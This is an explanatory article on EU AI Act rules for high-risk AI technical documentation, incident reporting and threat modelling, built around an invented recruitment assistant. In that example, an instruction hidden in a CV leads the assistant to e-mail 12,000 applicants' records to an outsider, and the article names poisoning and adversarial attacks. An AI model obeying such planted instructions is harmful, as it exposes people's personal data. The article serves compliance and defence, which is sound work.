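# Technical documentation and serious-incident reporting for high-risk AI under EU law

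## Who the rules bind and when they apply

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended it in July 2026. The Act bans nine practices, sets transparency duties for some other systems and leaves most AI alone. Its heaviest rules concern "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores borrowers. Companies that sell these systems must, among other things, keep a technical file on the system and report serious incidents to the authorities.

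The AI Act regulates high-risk systems by the method the EU already uses for lifts, toys and medical devices. It sets requirements, which range from risk management and data quality to human oversight and cybersecurity. Before sale, the company carries out a conformity assessment, a process that demonstrates that the system meets those requirements, and affixes the CE marking to declare that it does. After sale, a national market surveillance authority supervises the system. If the authority finds that the system does not meet the requirements, it can order the company to fix, withdraw or recall it, normally with a deadline of at most 15 working days.

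Makers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, assess their own products. According to recital 43 of the Omnibus, biometric systems are at present the only stand-alone ones for which the Act may require assessment by an independent body. Much of what an authority knows about the inside of a self-assessed product will therefore come from the technical file, which it can demand, and from the incident reports it receives.

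In an invented example, a company develops a recruitment assistant, first sold in January 2028, that reads job applications, ranks candidates and sends e-mail. One applicant hides an instruction in a CV. The assistant follows it and e-mails 12,000 applicants' records to an outsider. Security researchers call this kind of attack prompt injection, and they call the unauthorised movement of data out of a system data exfiltration. The employer using the assistant notices on Monday 6 March 2028 and tells the company the next day.

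### Providers, deployers and the rest

Article 3 of the Act defines the actors. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the article with the July changes marked. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether paid or free. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except in a purely personal activity. In the example, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. An employer that built the same tool for its own hiring would be both. An importer brings into the EU a system that bears a non-EU company's name, and a distributor passes a system along the supply chain.

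The AI Act binds providers anywhere in the world that sell into the EU, as well as providers and deployers abroad when someone uses their system's output in the EU. It does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, systems made solely for scientific research, or development work before a product reaches the market. It also exempts many free and open-source systems, but not high-risk ones.

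The European Commission's *Article 73*, the official consolidated text, places the reporting duty only on "Providers of high-risk AI systems placed on the Union market". Under Article 25, anyone who puts their own name on a high-risk system already on the market, or substantially modifies it, takes over the provider's obligations. So does anyone who turns an ordinary system to a high-risk purpose, which will probably surprise employers. A personnel department that uses a general chatbot, not sold for hiring, to rank applicants has, on a plain reading, become the provider of a high-risk system and must keep technical documentation and report incidents. The original company must then cooperate, hand over documentation and disclose known failure modes, unless it had clearly specified that nobody was to convert its system to high-risk use.

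National authorities normally handle supervision. Since 2 August 2026, however, the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, has been solely responsible for two kinds of systems. The first is systems built on a general-purpose AI model that the provider, or a company in the same group, also developed, with exceptions for regulated products, critical infrastructure and some public and financial bodies. The second is systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. If the recruitment assistant runs on a model licensed from an unrelated company, a national authority supervises its provider. The AI Office would instead supervise a model developer that sold its own hiring assistant.

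### What weight each text carries

The rules appear in texts with very different legal force, and much of the argument about documentation and incidents depends on which text supports a claim. The Act, including its annexes, binds everyone it addresses in every Member State without needing to be written into national law. Its recitals, the numbered paragraphs of reasoning before the articles, are not binding on their own. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that authorities and courts nevertheless use them to interpret the articles. A recital can help settle the meaning of an ambiguous phrase but cannot override clear wording.

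Commission guidelines carry more weight in practice than in law. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard nonetheless expects national authorities to follow the Commission's approach. The amended Article 99 supports this expectation, since Member States must take the Commission's guidelines on implementing the Act into account when they set and enforce penalties.

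Harmonised standards are technical specifications that the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. They are voluntary, but a provider that follows one gains a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. Authorities can still find a fault, and Article 79 lists shortcomings in a standard among the causes of non-compliance that an authority may have to report to its counterparts. The presumption is mostly theoretical for now. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated on 21 October 2026, counted one published standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, with the rest still in development.

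### Two routes to high-risk status

Article 6 classifies an AI system as high-risk because of either its use or the product it belongs to. Annex III lists the specific high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The list is exhaustive, though the Commission can amend it by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation.

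Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which means the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Under the European Commission's draft, putting a human in the loop does not take a system off the high-risk list, because the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems and that oversight does not change what the system is for. Terms of service that exclude high-risk uses also have no effect if the marketing promotes those uses. If the maker of a general-purpose product does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the draft treats them as part of the intended purpose.

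Article 6(3) exempts from high-risk classification systems that fall within a listed use but pose no significant risk. National Law Review lists the four cases it covers: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a human has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgment, or does preparatory work for an assessment. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before sale and register the system. The exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, meaning that they automatically process personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone.

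The recruitment assistant has little chance of avoiding high-risk classification. The European Commission's general overview, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk tool. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* reports that the draft guidelines include tools that score, rank or shortlist candidates where the ranking is the primary input for the decision. Ranking people by their CVs is also profiling on any ordinary reading, which rules out the exemption in Article 6(3).

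The provider might argue that the ranking engine is high-risk but the e-mail function, which leaks the records, is not. The Commission's draft would make that difficult. It treats components that jointly influence an individual decision as one system, and does the same for AI agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. A function stays outside only if it is "genuinely separable", goes into service independently and contributes nothing to the high-risk purpose. The e-mail function looks hard to separate, because the provider sells it inside the assistant and it writes to the candidates the assistant has ranked. This reading rests on a draft, however, and a provider with a modular product could contest it.

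The other route is through Annex I, a list of EU product-safety laws. An AI system qualifies if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and if that law requires an independent body to assess the product. The Omnibus narrowed this route by defining a safety component as one whose intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety, or whose failure would endanger people or property. Software that only assists users, optimises performance or adds convenience does not count unless its failure would put health and safety at risk.

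None of the Commission's interpretations is final. It was due to issue the classification guidelines by 2 February 2026 but published only a draft, on 19 May. The consultation closed in July, and on 20 November Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reported that the Commission had still not adopted the final version.

### The dates, and why they moved

| Date | What begins to apply |
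|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions and the first prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on general-purpose AI models, governance and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Everything without a date of its own, including Chapter IX on monitoring, incident reporting and market surveillance |
| 2 December 2027 | Classification, requirements and operators' duties for Annex III systems |
| 2 August 2028 | The same for Annex I products |
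| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Under the 2024 text, the Annex III rules would have started on 2 August 2026 and the Annex I rules a year later. In recital 40 of the Omnibus, the legislature explained that it delayed them because standards, common specifications and guidance were late, several Member States had not yet set up their authorities, and keeping the original timetable would have added compliance costs that outweighed the benefits. The Commission had requested the standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, but the standards bodies missed both that deadline and an extended one of August 2025.

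The new dates in the Omnibus are fixed and do not depend on when standards are ready. Legal 500 advises companies not to plan on another extension. Providers could therefore face binding requirements in December 2027 with few finished standards to show how to meet them.

The Omnibus moved the EU's Machinery Regulation, which covers products such as AI-guided industrial presses, from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B. Only a handful of the AI Act's articles apply to Section B products, and these don't include the requirement for a technical file or the duty to report serious incidents under Article 73. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, including ones that reflect the AI Act's rules on monitoring and serious incidents. These must apply by 2 August 2028.

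### Systems already on the market

Article 111(2) exempts operators of high-risk systems put on the market before the high-risk rules start to apply, unless the system's design changes significantly on or after that date. The ban on prohibited practices applies regardless. The Omnibus set this cut-off in place of 2 August 2026, but the draft classification guidelines and some commentary on them still use the old date.

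Under Recital 39, the exemption applies to a system's "type and model", so one unit lawfully sold before the cut-off exempts every later unit of the same design. The recruitment assistant went on sale in January 2028 and falls under the Act in full. If its provider had sold a single copy in November 2027, the unchanged product would still have been exempt in March 2028, and the leak of 12,000 records would have triggered no duty under Article 73. Legal 500 warns companies considering an early launch that a later redesign would bring their systems under the Act.

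Recital 177 of the original Act treats a "significant change" as equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification", which Article 3 defines as a change that the provider did not foresee in its initial conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. This definition is hard to apply to exempt systems, which will not have had an initial assessment, and harder still to software that its provider updates every few weeks. Replacing the language model inside a hiring tool ought to count, but the text gives little help in judging a series of small adjustments. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes.

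### Does anyone owe an incident report today?

As of December 2026, Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, but the rule that identifies those systems does not yet apply. The amended Article 113, which *Entry into Force and Application* prints in full, makes the Act apply from 2 August 2026 apart from listed exceptions. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, which is not on the list. Article 6, which determines whether a system is high-risk, is in Chapter III and does not apply to any system until 2 December 2027.

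There is a reasonable argument that the duty to report serious incidents already applies. The *Article 73* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the article's start date as 2 August 2026. The legislature listed the exceptions to that date carefully, down to a single paragraph of Article 6, and could easily have added Article 73. Article 6 is also in force, though it does not yet apply, so it can already be used to identify high-risk systems, such as a CV-ranking tool, which falls within Annex III. The purpose of reporting supports the same reading. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes reporting as an early warning system, and a warning in 2026 would be as useful as one in 2028.

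On the other hand, a system is high-risk in law only because Article 6 classifies it, and a classification that does not apply has no effect. The Omnibus also contains signs that its drafters saw incident reporting as part of the postponed package. Recital 42 sets the machinery versions of Articles 72 and 73 to start by August 2028, expressly to align them with the high-risk rules. The Commission's guidance on post-market monitoring plans, another Chapter IX duty, is not due until September 2027. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the draft guidance, gave August 2026 as the start of incident reporting. But it was published before the postponement, when the duty and the Annex III classification still had the same start date, so it does not settle the question.

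The better view is that no provider owes an Article 73 report today on a system already on the market. Article 111(2) almost settles the question, because it exempts operators of high-risk systems marketed before December 2027 from "this Regulation", not merely Chapter III, with an exception only for prohibited practices. Even if Article 73 already applies, and even if Article 6 can be used to define "high-risk" before it applies, those operators fall outside the Act until the system is redesigned after the cut-off. "The date of application of Chapter III" is arguably not a single date, since parts of that chapter apply already, but Recital 39 resolves this by referring to the time before "the relevant provisions" apply. Only the Court of Justice could rule on the question authoritatively, and a case seems unlikely to reach it before December 2027, when the point becomes moot for new systems.

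Article 111(2) does not exempt a system that is still being tested, because it has not reached the market, and the Act's general exclusion for development work does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Article 60, which has applied since August 2026, governs such tests of Annex III systems and requires whoever runs them to report serious incidents under Article 73. An authority that learns of a serious incident may suspend or end the test under Article 76. The missing classification rule could still lead a court to doubt whether the reporting duty applies to these tests, but this is less of a problem because Article 60 refers to Annex III directly. A company that tests a hiring tool on real applicants this winter would be wise to assume that the duty applies.

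## What the technical documentation must contain

Technical documentation is the file in which a provider shows that its high-risk system meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. *Article 11*, in the European Commission's official consolidated text, requires the provider to write the file before the system goes on sale and to keep it up to date. The file must give national authorities and notified bodies (independent organisations approved to assess products) the information they need to judge whether the system complies. The recruitment assistant went on sale in January 2028, so its provider had to finish the file before then, and writing it in March, after the leak, would be too late.

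The European Commission's *Annex IV* sets the minimum content in nine points, which it qualifies with the words "at least" and "as applicable". A provider may therefore add information but may omit only what does not apply to its system, such as photographs of a casing for a software-only product. The Omnibus did not change these points, though the Commission can amend them by delegated act as technology develops. The assistant and the sample entries below are invented, and the entries assume that the assistant runs on a language model licensed from an unrelated company.

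### What the system is

Point 1 is a general description of the system. It covers the intended purpose, the provider's name, the version, the other hardware and software the system can interact with, the forms in which the provider sells it, the user interface and the instructions for use. For the recruitment assistant, the provider might write that version 1.0 is the first version, and that the system ranks applications for office jobs and proposes a shortlist to a recruiter. The description might add that the system runs as a web service, reads CVs in PDF and Word format, connects to the employer's applicant database and mail server, and sends e-mail to applicants.

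An assessor can check nearly every word of that description against the product, including whether the settings page offers a connection that the file omits, or whether the brochures promote a use that the stated purpose leaves out, such as choosing whom to dismiss. The mention of the mail server seems minor at first, but after the leak an investigator would want to see it early, because it shows the provider knew that a system that read strangers' documents could also write to strangers.

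### How the provider built and tested it

Point 2 is the longest, with eight parts.

| Part of point 2 | Entry for the recruitment assistant | What an assessor could check |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Development steps, including third-party models and tools | Licensed language model, October 2027 release, no further training; own code for scoring and e-mail | Whether employers are using the same release |
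| (b) Design choices, what the system optimises for, trade-offs | Ranks by fit with the job description; ignores names, photographs and dates of birth; gives up some accuracy in exchange for written reasons | Whether changing only the name on a CV changes its rank |
| (c) Architecture and computing resources | Diagram of file reader, language model, scoring module, shortlist and e-mail module | Whether one application, traced through the system, follows the diagram |
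| (d) Data: origin, selection, labelling, cleaning | Test set of 8,000 past applications from six employers, labelled with the recruiters' decisions | Whether those applicants resemble the people who now apply |
| (e) Assessment of human oversight | Recruiter sees reasons for each rank and confirms the shortlist; e-mails go out without confirmation | Whether recruiters have the time and information to overturn a ranking |
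| (f) Changes planned in advance | Monthly update to the list of job titles; new tests before any change of model | Whether later updates stayed within the plan |
| (g) Validation and testing | Test report on version 1.0 of 12 November 2027, signed by the head of testing, with logs | Whether a rerun gives the same figures |
| (h) Cybersecurity measures | List of the measures in place | Whether each one works; how detailed the list must be is a dispute of its own |

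Part (g) is the most useful part for an outsider trying to hold the provider to account. Annex IV requires test logs and "all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons", which on its plain wording bars a provider from filing only the good results. The date shows whether the tests came before the sale, and the signature identifies someone the authority can question. If the only signed report covers version 0.9 while employers use version 1.0, an official can spot the gap without any knowledge of machine learning.

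Part (f) can save the provider work. The European Commission notes in its answers to common questions that a substantial modification, which by definition the provider did not foresee, may require a new conformity assessment. A provider that describes its planned updates and the tests it will run on each has a good argument that it can make those updates without a new assessment. An entry that mentions only periodic improvements to the model probably would not support this argument, because nobody could tell afterwards which changes it covered.

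Part (d) is hard to apply when a provider builds on another company's model. Under the amended Article 10, the data quality rules cover only the test data when a provider develops a system without techniques that involve training AI models. The assistant's provider trained nothing, so it might document only its test set. An authority could respond that the language model is part of the system and that another company trained it. The text does not settle the point, and Annex IV requires data sheets only "where relevant".

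### Limits, metrics and risks

Point 3 covers how well the system works and where it fails. It includes overall accuracy, accuracy for particular groups of people, foreseeable unintended outcomes, sources of risk to health, safety and fundamental rights, the human oversight measures already mentioned, and the input the system needs. The assistant's entry might state that its shortlists match experienced recruiters' choices in 84% of cases overall, but in only 76% for applicants with a long career break and 71% for CVs submitted as scanned images. An assessor can repeat the test for one of those groups or look for a group that the provider did not test.

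Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues (2025) give a real example of such an entry in *TechOps*, a set of open-source templates for the AI Act. They documented a neural network that extracts a customer's silhouette from photographs so that an online shop can recommend clothing sizes. The network performs well across genders and skin tones. It performs measurably worse for some body shapes, but even there its average error is smaller than that of a trained person taking measurements. These details are more useful to an assessor than a single accuracy score. Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues also point out that small errors can grow as they pass through a larger product, so whoever builds on the network should test the whole product for the same weakness.

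Point 4 of the annex requires the provider to explain why its performance metrics suit the system. For the hiring assistant, the provider might write that agreement with recruiters is easy to measure but reproduces the recruiters' prejudices, so it also reports what share of men and women, and of older and younger applicants, reach the shortlist. A reader can check the explanation by logic. For example, if the sales material promises to find the applicants who will do the job best, agreement with past recruiters does not show that the product does this.

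Point 5 requires a detailed description of the risk management system under Article 9, the process by which the provider identifies and reduces risks. For example, an entry in the assistant's risk register might state that applicants with foreign diplomas rank too low, and rate this risk as likely and serious. It might add that the provider introduced a table of equivalent qualifications in September 2027, that the gap had halved by the October retest, and that the product manager accepts the remaining risk and reviews it each quarter. An assessor can check this entry against the rest of the file. The table should appear in the architecture description and the retest among the signed reports, and someone should have notes of the quarterly review.

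### Changes, standards and monitoring

Under point 6, the provider describes relevant changes made over the system's life. The assistant's entry for 14 February 2028 might record that version 1.1 added e-mail replies to applicants' questions, and explain why the provider considers this a minor change. An assessor would compare the entry with the history in the provider's code repository and with the changes planned under point 2(f), which do not include e-mail replies.

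A provider that overwrites old entries when it updates the file destroys the evidence of what it used to believe. Lucaj and colleagues recommend freezing each version of the documentation so that anyone can reconstruct the state of the system at a given time. Article 11 does not state this explicitly, but an authority investigating the leak would need the file as it stood when the records leaked, not a version the provider improved on 8 March.

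Point 7 lists the harmonised standards the provider has applied whose references have appeared in the EU's Official Journal. If the provider has applied none, it must describe in detail how it meets each requirement and list any other standards it used. Most early files will need a long entry here, because the one standard published so far, on quality management, relates to a different section of the Act from the requirements point 7 covers. For the assistant, the entry on human oversight might explain that recruiters confirm each shortlist and that the provider tested the screen with 20 of them. The assessor then has to judge that solution without a standard to measure it against.

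Point 8 is a copy of the EU declaration of conformity, the provider's formal statement that the system meets the requirements. The assistant's declaration would name version 1.0 and be dated January 2028 or earlier. The assessor checks that the name, version and date match the rest of the documentation.

Point 9 covers monitoring after sale, including the post-market monitoring plan, which sets out how the provider will collect and use data on the system's performance. The assistant's provider might plan to track the share of rankings that recruiters overturn each week and the shortlist rates by sex and age each month, and to set an alert for whenever the system sends more than 20 applicants' details to one address. An assessor can ask for last month's figures to check that the provider is carrying out the plan.

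The Commission was originally going to impose a single template for this plan. The Omnibus removed that power to give providers more flexibility, and instead required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 September 2027 with a template, which is voluntary according to Recital 41. If the Commission meets the deadline, providers of Annex III systems will have three months to use the template before the rules apply.

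Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has moved faster and published a numbered series of technical guides to the high-risk rules. According to Mondaq's summary, Guide 13 describes a monitoring system made up of indicators, logs, automatic alerts and screens for the staff who watch them. It also covers periodic tests of speed and accuracy, basic training for supervisors and a contingency plan. The guide does not bind other national authorities, but it is a reasonable starting point for a provider with nothing else to go on.

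### Information that only the supplier has

Much of points 2 and 3 concerns facts the assistant's provider does not have. The company that trained the language model knows what data it used, which weaknesses its tests found and what changed between releases. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies a model, tool, service or component for it to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The amended text names AI models expressly. It exempts suppliers of free and open-source components, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

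The Omnibus also strengthened the duty to help a company that turns another provider's ordinary system into a high-risk one. The original provider must now give that company targeted technical access, including for testing and validation. Breaching either duty can lead to fines, which gives small companies some leverage they previously lacked.

It may not be enough. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) studied a product very like the assistant, which parses CVs and job descriptions, converts them into numerical form, scores the match and produces a shortlist for a human recruiter. It uses other companies' general-purpose models at several of these stages. Working with AI developers and compliance staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, they turned Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into a checklist of questions for the provider.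 They then looked for questions the provider could not answer from its own knowledge, taking into account the Act and the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models.

Punzi and colleagues conclude that gaps remain. Makers of closed models keep technical details secret, and even an open model's workings can be impossible to follow. The company that builds the finished product is still responsible for it, so its documentation lacks whatever the model's maker withholds. They applied their checklist only to a simplified example and left empirical evaluation to later work, so they have identified where gaps are likely but have not measured how often they occur.

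If a supplier withholds information needed for the technical documentation, the assistant's provider can test the model's behaviour itself, negotiate for the missing facts, or buy from a more forthcoming supplier. Recording that the supplier declined to answer is honest, but Article 11 requires documentation that demonstrates compliance, and an authority could reasonably find that an unanswered item does not do that. Article 25(4) does not list the minimum information a supplier must disclose, so until the Commission issues its guidelines on Article 25, what the provider obtains will depend largely on bargaining power.

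### Keeping the file and showing it to others

*Article 18*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider to keep the technical documentation available to national authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service, along with its quality management documents, the declaration of conformity and any decisions by notified bodies. For the first version of the assistant, that means until January 2038. The article does not specify whether each new version starts a new ten-year period, so a careful provider would count from the last version it sold. If a provider goes bankrupt or closes, national law determines how the documentation stays available. Banks and other financial institutions keep it with the records they already keep under financial services law.

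The file is not public. Article 11 does not give access to rejected applicants or to the employer that uses the assistant, which receives instructions for use instead. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as an equality body investigating whether the assistant disadvantages older applicants, can obtain documentation when their work requires it. Since the Omnibus, they request it through the market surveillance authority, which must pass on what it holds and, where necessary, request the rest from the provider without undue delay.

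A provider whose AI system is part of a product under Section A of Annex I, such as a medical device, writes a single file that meets both the AI Act and the product law. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must adopt delegated acts that specify where product law already gives equal or better protection. In those cases the Act's requirements, including those on documentation, can be limited, which may shorten the file.

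### The simplified form

The original Act allowed small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) to present the Annex IV information in simplified form. The Omnibus extended this to small mid-caps, which are modestly sized companies too large to count as SMEs. When the European Commission proposed the change, it estimated that its relief measures for small mid-caps, including this one, would help a further 8,250 companies.

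The simplified form for small companies does not appear to exist yet. In early December 2026 the official text still provided that the Commission "shall establish" it, with no deadline, and the Commission had not announced a form. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* announces a different template, for deployers who must assess a system's effect on people's rights. A small company that wants to simplify its documentation must use the official form, so until there is one, a start-up selling a hiring tool has to plan for the full Annex IV.

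Even a finished form will probably save less work than its name suggests, because it changes how a company presents the nine points without removing any. Article 11 also obliges notified bodies to accept the form but does not mention market surveillance authorities, the only outsiders who will ever read the documentation for most hiring tools. It would be strange for an authority to reject a form that the Act prescribes, though it could still find that the answers are not detailed enough.

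### What happened when people tried it

Nobody has yet had to submit an Annex IV file, so the evidence on how the requirement works comes from trials. Lucaj and colleagues wrote separate templates for data, models and finished applications, so that each team documents its own part and refers to the others. They revised the templates three times after interviews with 15 people, mostly researchers, developers and managers in industry, and tested them on a data set, a model and a system that monitors safety on building sites.

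Thirteen of the 15 participants did not know what the Act required them to document; the other two were legal academics. Eight complained about entering the same information in several places, and seven found the templates overwhelming for someone who works on one part of a system. Some developers could not see why they should record hyperparameters, the settings that govern how a model learns. Others doubted that they would log anything their tools did not record automatically. Lucaj and colleagues concede that documentation this thorough takes a lot of time and may be unsustainable.

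The study recruited some participants through other participants' contacts, and no authority or notified body assessed a completed file. It is therefore decent evidence that the work is hard and unfamiliar, but it does very little to show that a file written on these templates would pass.

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) examined how people assess technical documentation for compliance. It used a language model to write 120 excerpts of documentation for fictional systems in eight high-risk uses, including hiring, with two thirds intended to violate the Act. Six people with legal training then graded the excerpts on a scale from 1 (very probably not compliant) to 5, with three grading each excerpt. Agreement was moderate, at 0.651 on a measure where 1 is perfect, and rose to 0.786 when two graders were excluded, one who tended to grade high and one who tended to grade low.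 The graders disagreed most on an excerpt about risk management in credit scoring, which they graded 1, 5 and 5.

Two competent readers could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same file. The graders saw only short excerpts, each concerned with one article, and could not ask for a log or question an engineer. Real assessors can do both, so they should agree more often. But standards would improve agreement at least as much as longer files would.

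Estimates of the time and cost of compliance are old and rough. Marino and colleagues cite three, all published in 2021, when the Act was still a proposal: up to two and a half days for a compliance assessment, €7,500 per system, and up to 17% of the cost of an AI project. They come from different studies and are hard to reconcile, since €7,500 would be 17% of a project costing only about €44,000. None isolates the technical file, includes the years of updates, or accounts for language models that can now draft much of the file.

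### Does anybody read it?

*Simplifying European AI Regulation*, an October 2025 policy brief, lists excessive and redundant documentation among the main criticisms of the Act.

Critics can point to repetition in the annex, which requires a basic description of the user interface twice within point 1 and the human oversight measures under both point 2 and point 3. A more serious criticism is that no outsider need read the file before the product goes on sale, because companies assess most stand-alone high-risk systems themselves. The Act sets no minimum number of files that authorities must inspect afterwards, and customers and the public never see them. In the *AIReg-Bench* experiment, a small, cheap language model wrote documentation for systems that did not exist, and the legal graders typically rated it 4 out of 5 for plausibility. A provider could therefore quickly produce a plausible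 file without having managed any risks.

Defenders of the file can argue that its main reader is an authority investigating after something has gone wrong. When the market surveillance authority learns in March 2028 that the assistant has e-mailed out 12,000 people's records, it can demand the documentation and find out what the provider had tested, what it knew about the e-mail function and who signed for it. A provider that had invented its tests would then have to produce matching logs. Marino and colleagues cite research in which compliance assessors called technical documentation "the most important factor" in their judgement, and the experts they interviewed agreed.

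Reading documentation is also becoming less work. In the same experiment, the best of ten language models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the median human grade on all but 7 of the 120 excerpts, and much stronger models have appeared since. An authority could use such a model to screen hundreds of files and pick out the few that an official should read. It would need to choose the model carefully, because OpenAI's o3 mini, which was also tested, graded more generously than the human median on 54% of the excerpts.

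The reply to the critics works better for some parts of the file than for others. Signed test reports, logs, version histories and monitoring figures are hard to fake consistently, and an outsider can check them against the product. The critics are largely right about the descriptive passages, which are easy to generate and hard to disprove. Whether the threat of inspection keeps providers honest will depend on how often authorities ask for files once the rules apply in December 2027.

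## Whether the documentation must include a threat model

A threat model is a structured description of what an attacker or a failure could do to a system, how it could happen, what the effects would be, and which defences are in place. Security engineers usually write one before they choose protections. For the recruitment assistant, it would trace how a stranger's CV could lead to an e-mail containing other applicants' records.

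Annex IV does not use the term "threat model". Point 2(h) requires the provider to document only the "cybersecurity measures put in place". The assistant's provider might therefore write five lines: encryption of stored and transmitted data, two-factor login for recruiters, a filter that strips hidden text from CVs, an e-mail module that writes only to addresses in the applicant database, and a yearly penetration test, in which hired specialists try to break in. Even if all five are true, whether they are enough depends on how point 2(h) relates to Articles 9, 11 and 15.

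### The case for a plain list

Where legislators wanted more detailed documentation, they asked for it explicitly. Point 5 of the same annex requires a "detailed description" of the risk management system, and point 2(g) requires signed test reports. For the most capable general-purpose models, Annex XI requires a detailed description of adversarial testing, in which testers attack the model on purpose. The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, which sets security rules for hardware and software products, requires manufacturers to include a cybersecurity risk assessment in their technical documentation. Parliament and Council adopted that regulation in the same year as the AI Act but did not put the same requirement in point 2(h). A provider that breaches its obligations risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, which is a heavy penalty for missing a requirement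 that a company has to infer.

Keeping the file short also helps security, because a good threat model shows where a system is weakest. Authorities must keep the documentation they receive confidential, but it can pass from a market surveillance authority to a body that protects fundamental rights, and each additional recipient increases the risk of a leak.

Supporters of this reading can accept that threat analysis is useful. They can argue that Article 15 governs how secure the product must be, that any competent provider will analyse threats to achieve that security, and that the working papers can stay in the company's own systems until an authority investigates.

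### The case that the file must explain the threats

Under Article 11, the file must demonstrate compliance with every requirement for high-risk systems, including Article 15(5). That paragraph requires these systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their vulnerabilities. The technical solutions must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". An official who sees only the five lines cannot tell whether the measures suit the risks, because the file does not identify any risks.

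Article 15(5) then lists the attacks that the solutions must address "where appropriate":

- data poisoning, which means tampering with the data that trains a model;
- model poisoning, which means tampering with pre-trained components;
- adversarial examples or model evasion, which are inputs designed to make the model err;
- confidentiality attacks, which extract information the system should keep secret;
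- model flaws, which are weaknesses in the model itself.

The assistant's provider did not train any model, so data poisoning is a minor threat to it. A tampered language model or a CV written to manipulate the assistant is much more serious. The words "where appropriate" allow the provider to leave out defences against data poisoning. But if the documentation doesn't mention data poisoning, a reader can't tell whether the provider judged the attack irrelevant or never considered it.

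Article 9 also requires the provider to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, adopt targeted measures, test them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Privacy and the protection of personal data are fundamental rights under the EU Charter, so a leak of applicants' records belongs in this analysis. The risk from a hidden instruction in a CV belongs there too, because it arises while the employer is using the assistant as intended. This holds even if the instruction is not "misuse", which a lawyer could argue because the applicant is not the system's user.

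Annex IV brings that analysis into the technical documentation. Point 5 covers the description of the Article 9 process, and a provider that has applied no harmonised standard must also explain under point 7 how it meets Article 15. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) supports reading the articles together. It classified six of the eight requirements it found in Article 15 as addressing AI-specific risks, and found that Articles 9, 11 and 12 mainly concern process and documentation. On that reading, Article 15 sets the subject of the security analysis, and the duty to carry it out and document it comes mostly from the other articles.

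This argument does not cover every threat. Article 9 covers only risks to people's health, safety and rights that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or through information to users. A competitor who copies the scoring code harms the company rather than the applicants, so that threat has no obvious place under point 5. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) likewise reads Article 15 as covering how a system behaves when someone interferes with it, not theft of the underlying model. A provider's complete internal threat model will usually cover more than the file needs.

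### What the draft standard, the Spanish guide and the Cyber Resilience Act add

The most detailed evidence comes from prEN 18282, the draft harmonised standard on AI cybersecurity, which the European standards bodies published for comment in May 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026). The draft has separate clauses on identifying vulnerabilities, identifying threats and determining risks, and it links all three to the choice of measures. Clause 12, on documentation, has headings for relevant circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats, cybersecurity risks, and technical measures and testing. These headings name the parts of a threat model, though they do not use the term. Where a particular technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use another if it justifies the choice in the technical documentation.

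Following the draft does not yet give a provider a presumption of conformity, because no reference to a finished version has appeared in the EU's Official Journal. According to its cover, the draft is not a European Standard and may change. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, gave 15 July 2026 as the end of the public enquiry. If clause 12 stays in the final version, a provider that wants the presumption will have to document threats. Point 7 will still apply to a provider that ignores the standard. Meanwhile, providers can apply ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026), a published set of baseline security requirements for AI models and systems, and list it under point 7 as another standard.

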